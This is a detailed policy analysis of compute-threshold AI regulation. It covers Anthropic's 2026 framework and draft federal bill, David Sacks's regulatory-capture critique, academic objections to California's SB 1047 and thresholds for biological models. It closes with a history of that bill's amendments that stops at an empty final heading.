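Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the word "only" to describe which models and companies the rules should cover.

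The duties would be considerably heavier than California's. A developer would have to:

- test its models for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse;
- publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months;
- engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review;
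- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- protect its models against theft, and hire people to try to break in;
- certify every year that it had followed its framework.

The framework also calls for a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and offers legislators several options. A company of seven people could not carry out this programme for $2 million, so the size test matters a great deal.

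On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, attacked it the next day. In the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, he accepted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but said that the bill's 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. According to Stanciuc, the government could have blocked a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal court first.

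Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the developer could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later.

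Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, was not satisfied. He thinks the government must be able to take a dangerous model offline before arguing about it in court, because some disasters can't be undone.

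Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks responded on November 30, arguing that the costs would fall on smaller firms and independent developers, while better-funded laboratories could absorb them, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

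### Who would be covered at 10^25

Whether Sacks is right depends mostly on the size test. The table shows how three rules would apply to hypothetical developers. The last column uses the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer, which covers any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 with no size test | FRONTIER Act definition |
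|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $20 million in revenue, $80 million in research spending, model of 2×10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Startup: $200 million in revenue, $600 million in research spending, model of 2×10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory: no revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending, model of 8×10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large AI company: $5 billion in AI revenue, largest model 6×10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
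| Software company: $700 million in AI revenue, lightly fine-tunes an open model of 3.8×10^25 FLOP | Unclear | Unclear | No |

Sacks's prediction is wrong under the June framework, because very few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter thought that a handful of promising startups could, given how much it now costs to compete at the frontier. The drawback of this leniency, shown in the second row, is that a startup with one of the world's largest models would have no duties.

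The October draft is harder to judge. Cimino called it a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that the size test was meant to carry over, but he also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. If it contained the test, the answers in the first column apply. If it had only the 10^25 threshold, Sacks had good reason to complain, because the hundred or more models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would include many from companies far from the frontier.

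The software company in the last row poses a problem under either version. The framework covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but leaves unclear whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts. At 10^26 the question is still mostly theoretical, but startups already build on open models above 10^25. Adding a sentence that limits the count to a developer's own computation would address much of Sacks's objection.

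### Whether leading models use 10^27 FLOP

Sacks also argued that 10^25 is far too low to describe the frontier. EconoTimes reports his view that it is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Reaching 10^27 in pretraining on 50 trillion tokens would take a model with about 3.3 trillion active parameters:

10^27 ÷ (6 × 5×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^12

That is more than Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion. A closed model could be larger, and reinforcement learning adds to the total compute, so some company may have reached 10^27. But Epoch AI estimates that only three models exceed even 10^26, and Anthropic disclosed four days after Sacks spoke that some leading models were below it.

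10^27 is therefore too high as a description of leading models in general. The training compute of some of them is within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks could not have known Anthropic's figures in November.

The correction weakens Sacks's claim that 10^25 has nothing to do with the frontier, but not his worry about costs. If a leading company can build an excellent model with less than 10^26 FLOP, a startup using similar methods could too, and a 10^25 threshold with no size test would cover that startup. Sacks would do better to argue for a clear size test than for a higher threshold, because a law set at 10^26 would not cover some of the models he calls the true frontier.

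### Evidence about motives

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the fuller charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate rival startups and open models.

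Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft also publish safety frameworks, so Anthropic is not the only company that could comply. Several large companies could still capture regulators together. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of such alliances in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they believed in them and bootleggers supported because they profited. Anthropic could have both motives, so proof that its leaders sincerely fear AI would not show that its proposals are free of self-interest.

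A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, so the fact that the rules would cost Anthropic money does not settle the charge of regulatory capture either. It is more useful to ask what Anthropic chose when its interests conflicted with its stated aims.

Anthropic's position on small companies counts against Sacks's charge. In 2025, its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting developers with less than about $100 million in revenue, or with less than about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million, whereas a company that wanted to burden startups would have lowered it. But small startups are not Anthropic's main competitors, and the exemption would not help a well-funded challenger such as the new laboratory in the table. If Anthropic wanted to slow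 down its rivals, it would want the law to cover companies like that one.

The choice of 10^25 is also some evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the lower threshold would cover more of them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. Anthropic knew its own training figures and the public did not, so a company in its position that wanted to avoid oversight could have kept quiet. The lower threshold's effect on Anthropic depends on its largest models. If Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26, California's law already covers the company, and a lower threshold would mainly add reports on its other models. If they used less, a lower threshold could bring the whole company under duties it would otherwise avoid. In both cases, rivals with efficient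 training methods would face the same change, so the evidence of sincerity is weak.

The October draft, however, gives some reason to think Anthropic was protecting itself. In June, Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators and rating them so that developers couldn't pick a lenient one. It had also said that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as the framework. The draft had no licensing, and it would have overridden state laws anyway. Both changes would have loosened the constraints on Anthropic. Cimino's explanation is that a draft has to attract members of Congress who want limits on regulation. That may be true, but a company protecting itself could give the same explanation.

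This is evidence of a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks alleges. Sacks says Anthropic wants strict rules to keep others out, whereas Hashim says the company's business interests produced weak rules. A single law could fit both descriptions if it required expensive paperwork from everyone but put few real limits on the leading companies. A size test would exempt small companies from the paperwork, leaving only Hashim's complaint.

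The same scrutiny applies to a16z, which told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. A high revenue threshold would exempt most companies of that kind, but the firm's policy network also opposed the Illinois law, whose fuller duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Appenzeller and Perault had recommended that sort of test. The network's opposition suggests that the firm objects to the duties themselves, and not only to their cost for startups.

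Documents written before the dispute would be better evidence about Anthropic, such as an internal analysis of which competitors a 10^25 threshold would cover. The bill that Anthropic has promised to revise will also be informative. If the size test stays in, licensing the evaluators and making it easier to block a model would burden Anthropic considerably but do little to exclude startups.

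## Objections from academic and public-interest researchers

Professors and graduate students were among the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, even though universities and non-profit laboratories earn little from AI and rarely train a model near 10^26 FLOP. Apertus, the open model that a Swiss public consortium released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training used about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, a lot for an academic project. Some people who want much stricter control of AI also dislike compute thresholds.

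### How a rule for companies can reach a university

A university could feel the effects of such a rule in four ways:

- **Dependence on companies' models.** Academics who study large models mostly use weights that companies publish. If a law persuades a company to stop publishing, researchers lose the model even though the law places no duty on them.
- **Pooled training runs.** Several universities may train one model together on a public supercomputer. SB 1047 counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as a single developer. It also priced computing at the average market rate for cloud services, so free time on a public machine would have counted towards its $100 million test.
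- **Lower thresholds for particular fields.** Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, which is about $70,000 of computing at Heim and Koessler's price.
- **Duties on people who modify models.** Reaching SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $21 million, but the EU's can be far lower. A laboratory that fine-tunes an ordinary model whose original compute nobody can estimate becomes a provider at 3.3×10^22 FLOP, or about $23,000. The EU AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a laboratory that publishes its weights for any use may not qualify.

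Researchers' dependence on open-weight models matters most in practice, because it affects every laboratory that downloads one. Harm from this dependence is also the hardest to demonstrate. No open-weight model with a known compute figure has passed 10^26 FLOP, so SB 1047 would not have covered any of the models that academics are known to rely on.

### Fei-Fei Li's article and the bill of August 2024

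Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made the best-known academic case against SB 1047. In an August 6 article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted damage to the public sector, universities and small companies. The July 3 version of the bill was current at the time, and the legislature amended it on August 19 and 22, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Some of Li's claims fit the July version better than the bill that passed.

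| Li's claim | What the bill provided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer is liable if someone misuses its model | Liability for breaking the bill's duties, not for every misuse | Overstated |
| A "kill switch" could delete programs that others build on | A duty to be able to shut models down; unclear in July about copies held by others | Partly fair to the draft |
| The bill covers models above a compute level or above $100 million | A model had to pass both tests | Wrong |
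| Academia would be covered if its funding grew | Only for a single model costing over $100 million | Possible but remote |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | It covered only catastrophic harms | Correct |

The July draft was harsher on liability than the final bill. It would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. According to the think tank Brookings, the August amendments removed that power at Anthropic's request. But even the draft did not make developers liable for misuse they had taken proper care to prevent.

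The kill switch clause confused several readers. Marcus, unlike a16z, understood it to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and the final bill said so explicitly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener argued that this exclusion, like the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, reflected concerns from the open-source community. Li worried that people would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. Nobody can remotely delete weights stored on a university's own computers, so the greater danger to students was that a developer who could not comply would never publish the weights.

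Li accepted that no academic model was near the threshold; her concern was a future with more public investment. Hardly anyone else was near it either, and TIME reported that Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought the bill covered no existing system. The version that passed let a state agency change the compute number from 2027, but not the $100 million test. It also defined a developer as a "person" and ended its list of persons with "any other nongovernmental organization", so public universities were probably outside the bill. However, the University of California's governing board is legally a corporation, and a court might have read the list differently. Stanford, which is private, would have been covered.

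Li also ran a startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), enough to train one covered model if nearly half of it went on computing. Her article discusses small companies' interests without mentioning her own company, though having one doesn't make her arguments wrong.

### Letters from university researchers

Students and faculty of the University of California published an open letter against the bill at about the same time. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* counts 43 signatories from California universities, 21 academics from elsewhere and 6 people from industry. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce, lists seven University of California campuses, along with Stanford and the University of Southern California. Both publishers opposed the bill, and both quote the letter selectively. The signatories made three main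 claims:

1. The bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which would harm research.
2. Forecasting AI risks and assessing a model's "capability" are unscientific.
3. The bill's exemptions for open-weight models were near-term and insufficient.

The first claim, the dependence argument, rested on a prediction. The second was stronger. SB 1047 required developers to test whether their models, or modified versions of them, posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and in 2024 there was no accepted method for doing so. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that the federal guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. But the weakness of the tests also weakens the objection, because a university that can't measure a model's dangers can't show that the model is harmless.

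The third claim was reasonable when the researchers made it, because the bill allowed covered models to be redefined. A California State Assembly committee analysis confirms this power, which a16z also criticized. The fixed $100 million test in the final version addressed much of this concern.

A separate letter in September, *Open Letter*, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Most of its 228 signatories were founders, investors and engineers, but three Berkeley computer scientists were listed first. One of them, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would kill the open models that AI research needs, "including work on AI safety". William Wang of UC Santa Barbara wrote that it would divert money from core academic programmes. The bill's text gives little support for Wang's claim. It did not require any campus to spend money, and its plan for a public computing cluster would have taken effect only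 if the legislature funded it.

### Academics who supported the bill

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, wrote to California's leaders with Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell the day after Li's article appeared. They called the bill "the bare minimum" and argued that its requirements were lighter than those in Europe and China. They also praised its protection for employees who report dangers. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some could arrive within years.

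Their letter answers the complaint that startups would leave California. It says almost nothing about research beyond the general point that few organizations can spend $100 million on a model.

In *Yoshua Bengio*, a reply to Li that Senator Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source but does not regard it as "always good no matter the circumstances". His example is an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back. Bengio writes that compliance would be more than a formality for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

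That is a concession to Li, because it implies that a company might have to withhold a model that academics would like to study. Bengio thinks the protection is worth that loss, and that a democratic process should decide where to draw the line, rather than each company. Li doesn't say in her article what should happen if an open model could help someone cause mass casualties. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, complained about this omission in his letter to her.

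The two sides later moved closer. Li helped lead the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which defended thresholds as imperfect but necessary. In 2025 Russell and Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, supported SB 53, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, academics have less reason to fear it and can study what developers publish.

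### The lower threshold for biological models

Only Biden's order set a threshold clearly within reach of academic laboratories, because its limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousandth of the general one. The table shows the best-known models near or above that lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The figures are estimates from the usual formula, except for ESM3's, which its developers published.

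| Model | Year | Main developers | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 15B | 2022 | Meta | ~7×10^22 | 0.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | BioMap, a Chinese company, and Tsinghua University | ~6×10^23 | 6 |
| Evo | 2024 | Arc Institute and Stanford | ~1.3×10^22 | 0.13 |
| ESM3 98B | 2024 | EvolutionaryScale, a startup | 1.1×10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 7B | 2025 | Arc Institute, universities and Nvidia | ~1.0×10^23 | 1 |
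| Evo 2 40B | 2025 | Arc Institute, universities and Nvidia | ~2.2×10^24 | 22 |

The Arc Institute is a non-profit laboratory in California that works with Stanford, Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Training its largest Evo 2 model took 22 times the threshold amount of computing, which would cost about $1.6 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The institute released the model in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order, so most of the training probably happened while the order was in force. It is less clear whether the institute had to report the model, because the order placed the reporting duty on "companies".

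Researchers disagreed about how much regulation biological AI models need. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists, including the protein designer David Baker, signed voluntary commitments on AI protein design. They said its benefits far outweighed the potential for harm, and they promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Science* that August, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and governments should require tests of advanced biological models.

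A careless developer of a biological model can do great damage with little compute, as in the hypothetical outbreak described earlier, so a low threshold makes sense for safety. But it would also burden laboratories that have no compliance staff. Exempting academic laboratories would be difficult to justify, since a published model is equally useful to an attacker whoever trained it.

Compute may also be a worse proxy in biology than elsewhere. In 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford used fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The viruses were harmless to people, but the original Evo was trained with only about an eighth of the threshold compute. Regulators may learn more from what is in the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful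 for designing them. This precaution has limits, because other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning.

A better rule might apply to models trained on data about viruses that infect humans, and first require a short report. No compute-triggered state law has a data test or a lower compute threshold for biological models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders. This requirement would apply directly to universities but cost them little, and it would work regardless of which model produced the design.

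### The complaint that compute rules overlook present harms

Public-interest critics usually want more regulation than the companies do. They object that compute thresholds target imagined disasters and leave out systems that already hurt people. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in March 2023 against the proposed pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Hooker raised a version of it against thresholds in 2024.

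These critics object that compute thresholds miss harmful software that runs on ordinary computers. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on one such program, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much their care was predicted to cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

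Lofgren brought the complaint into the debate over SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She warned that the bill could hurt innovation "without any clear benefit for the public" and wrote that it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental effects and lost jobs. She also shared industry's fear that companies would leave California, whereas a critic like Gebru would not object if a harmful company left.

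One of the complaint's two arguments is that compute rules leave small harmful systems unregulated. This is true, but a law against one danger need not cover every other, and Colorado's act shows that a state can regulate hiring or lending software of any size. The gap is a reason to pass more laws, and it counts against a compute threshold only if legislators treat the threshold as their whole AI policy.

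The other argument is that legislators have limited time, so a law about catastrophes takes the place of one about discrimination. There is little support for this in California, which enacted several laws on deepfakes in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. There is more in Europe, where the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP were already in force. However, industry pressure and unfinished technical standards partly explain the delay, so it doesn't show that the compute rules caused it.

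### Exemptions for research

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. The exemption can matter even though the law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, because large universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If a private university in California trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, that income could bring it under SB 53's fuller duties even if it had never sold any AI. A test based on revenue from AI, like the one in Anthropic's framework, would avoid this.

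The exemption also has gaps. It does not cover the Arc Institute or EleutherAI, which are not accredited colleges, and a university that publishes a model for commercial use may lose it by no longer doing only academic research. An exemption for universities cannot help students who depend on a company's weights if the company stops publishing them.

### Public computing

Li complained that academics lack the computing power of large companies. Her article did not mention that SB 1047 contained a partial remedy, a public computing cluster called CalCompute for researchers and startups. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face welcomed CalCompute in a letter to Wiener that otherwise asked for changes to protect open source (Mozilla (2024)). Other opponents thought the legislature had removed the plan's substance. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*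 (2024) called what was left "a mere feasibility study".

SB 53 revived CalCompute in 2025, but nobody can train a model on it yet. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a consortium that would create a cluster for AI research and safety testing, though so far the consortium's task is to design one. Its framework is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, which listed no filing as of August 2026.

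The federal counterpart, the National AI Research Resource, is further along. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers time on government and donated computers, and in 2025 it began looking for an organization to run a permanent version. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. At Heim and Koessler's price, a single run of 10^26 FLOP would use about a sixth of that annual budget, which thousands of projects would have to share.

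Public computing could make universities less dependent on companies if it let them train good models of their own, as the Swiss consortium did. It would also help outsiders test other people's models, which takes far less compute than training them. But if public computing succeeded, it would bring academic models closer to the thresholds, which was Li's original worry. A state that pays for such a cluster could address this by having the cluster's staff do the safety paperwork for all its users.

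### Legal protection for independent testers

Many companies' terms of service forbid tests that researchers need to run, and a company can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith. Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047* urged legislators to scrap the bill and enact only that protection.

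A safe harbour would address part of the complaint about present harms, because a researcher could test a small hiring tool as freely as a frontier model. It would be a weak substitute for SB 1047, however, because it would not require developers to do any testing themselves, and outsiders usually get access only after release, when it is too late to keep dangerous open weights from spreading. The two would work better together, with developers publishing what they tested and outsiders checking it.

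Legal protection has advanced slowly. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI systems from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles to such testing came mainly from companies' control of their own services. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but not outside academics. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent AI auditors. Auditors normally work with a developer's consent, but the researchers who asked for a safe harbour also want to test products whose makers would refuse.

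## How the objections amended California's SB 1047 and figured in its veto

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before sending it to Governor Newsom. Most amendments narrowed the bill, but opposition grew. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). At the end of August the Assembly passed the final text 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

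### The main amendments

The table compares early and final versions of the disputed provisions. Most of the early text comes from the bill as Wiener introduced it, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final text comes from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

| Provision | Early text | Final text | Objection | Who raised it |
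|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing | The bill could cover startups | Startups and their investors |
| Fine-tuning | A modified copy stayed a derivative of the original, however much training someone added | The modifier becomes the developer at 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Developers can't answer for everyone who changes their models, and small modifiers need a clear exemption | Open-source developers, Anthropic |
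| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person" | Only those the developer controls | Nobody could release open weights | California Chamber of Commerce, a16z |
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division, funded by fees | An existing agency, under a nine-member board | Too much power over a field with no settled standards | Anthropic, a16z |
| Perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | A signed statement to the attorney general | An honest mistake could mean prison | Startups, a16z, Anthropic |
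| Fines | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat | The state would punish breaches of untested rules | Anthropic |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Nobody can guarantee that a model is safe | California Chamber of Commerce, Anthropic |

The cost test and the first limit on fine-tuning were in the bill by early June. Wiener announced the largest set of changes on August 15, when the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024)).

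A few amendments made the bill stricter. The February text left outside audits to the developer's judgment. In June the legislature required them from 2028, and in August it moved the date up to 2026, as the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. The legislature also required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the state.

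### How the bill came to depend more on compute

The February bill also covered any model likely to score about as well on standard tests as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The April 16 version (California Legislature) kept this clause and specified a comparison with a model trained in 2024. As methods improved, the clause would therefore have covered capable models trained with less and less compute, which would have addressed much of the complaint that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date.

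The clause was hard to apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, so developers would have had to guess how a model trained with 10^26 operations would score. The legislature had removed the clause by June. The bill then covered only models that exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, which gave startups more certainty but left out any efficient model that stayed below either one.

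In June the legislature removed a second test of capability. Under the February text, a developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination", and in April the legislature renamed it the "limited duty exemption". It worked somewhat like the rebuttable presumption in the EU AI Act, except that the developer decided for itself whether it qualified.

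The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. This was an overstatement, because a developer without the exemption could usually train its model if it met the bill's duties, and the February text let it claim the exemption after testing the finished model. The February text also barred a developer from beginning training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, but the final bill had no such ban.

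After industry complained that the exemption was badly designed, the Assembly committee abolished it instead of correcting its timing. The committee reasoned that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. Without the exemption, the bill relied more on cost and computation than it had in February, and Newsom later criticized it for relying on them.

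The $100 million test also limited how far the state could extend the law, because the agency that could revise the compute number could not change the cost test. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP:

$100 million ÷ $7 million × 10^25 ≈ 1.4×10^26 FLOP

The cost test was already stricter than the compute test. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the law would have covered no additional models, because a training run of that size costs far less than $100 million. If computing became half as expensive, a model would have needed about 2.9×10^26 FLOP to be covered. The cost test would have protected small developers well, but the law would have missed more models as computing got cheaper.

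### Fine-tuning and shutdown

The legislature took three attempts to settle who was responsible for a fine-tuned model. The June 5 version made whoever fine-tuned the model responsible once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. Later that month the legislature replaced the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP, and in August it added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. It also made clear that only a company's own fine-tuning counted, since the company might not know how much fine-tuning the model had already received.

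The committee worried about the opposite problem from industry. It cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A threshold near a third of the original compute therefore left the first developer responsible for many modifications that could make a safe model dangerous. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under all of them. The August minimum helped small modifiers but did not solve this problem.

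The shutdown duty also changed in stages. The June 5 version was meant to exclude open models by exempting copies held under a licence granted without discretion or separate negotiation. The Chamber of Commerce called this wording hard to interpret and insufficient. The committee then limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and in August the legislature applied the same limit to the original model.

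### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) had the clearest influence on the August amendments. In a July 23 letter, it said it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made a list of changes. It accepted that developers of models costing more than $100 million should have safety plans. It objected mainly to letting the state judge those plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic said its own plan had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. It feared that a state agency would turn poor practices into law.

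Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would design and publish their own plans, and the state would punish any developer that didn't publish one or lied about it. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from using its laptop in an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so it should have a duty to try.

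The legislature accepted only some of the requests:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly accepted, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Let developers decide what their safety plans contain | Rejected; the bill still set requirements |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but an existing agency took over its main tasks |
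| Let the state only raise the compute threshold | Rejected; the agency could raise or lower it |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Drop the rule requiring uniform public prices | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
| Set the fine-tuning limit at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly accepted, as $10 million plus a compute test |
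| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presents the new limit on fines as a response to worries about premature enforcement, and the move to "reasonable care" as a return to a familiar standard of negligence law. Brookings judged that the change of standard probably meant less rigour about safety but more legal certainty.

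The amendments also changed the maximum fine for a first violation from 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it. For the smallest covered model, the new maximum would have been about $10 million, whereas the bill's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack began at $500 million in damage. The state could also have sought damages, but a company might have been unable to pay claims of that size, which is the main weakness of relying on deterrence for rare disasters.

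### Objections that remained

Anthropic was the only major AI developer known to have softened its position because of the amendments. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. But Anthropic still worried that the state agency could enforce its views through binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* also describes Anthropic's support as cautious and notes that the legislature had not taken all of the company's suggestions.

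The other leading opponents did not move. OpenAI announced its opposition on August 21, after Wiener had published the amendments, and argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. Meta, a16z and the technology trade groups remained opposed. Several of their objections had survived the amendments:

- Developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions of their models would not cause a catastrophe.
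- The agency could still change the compute number from 2027.
- There was still no accepted way to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk.
- The bill still used computation and cost to decide which models it covered.

Only the last objection is about the trigger itself, and the amendments did not address it. Anthropic had not raised that objection. In its letter, it called the burden reasonable for a company that could afford a $100 million model and asked only that the state be able to raise the threshold later.

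### What Newsom objected to

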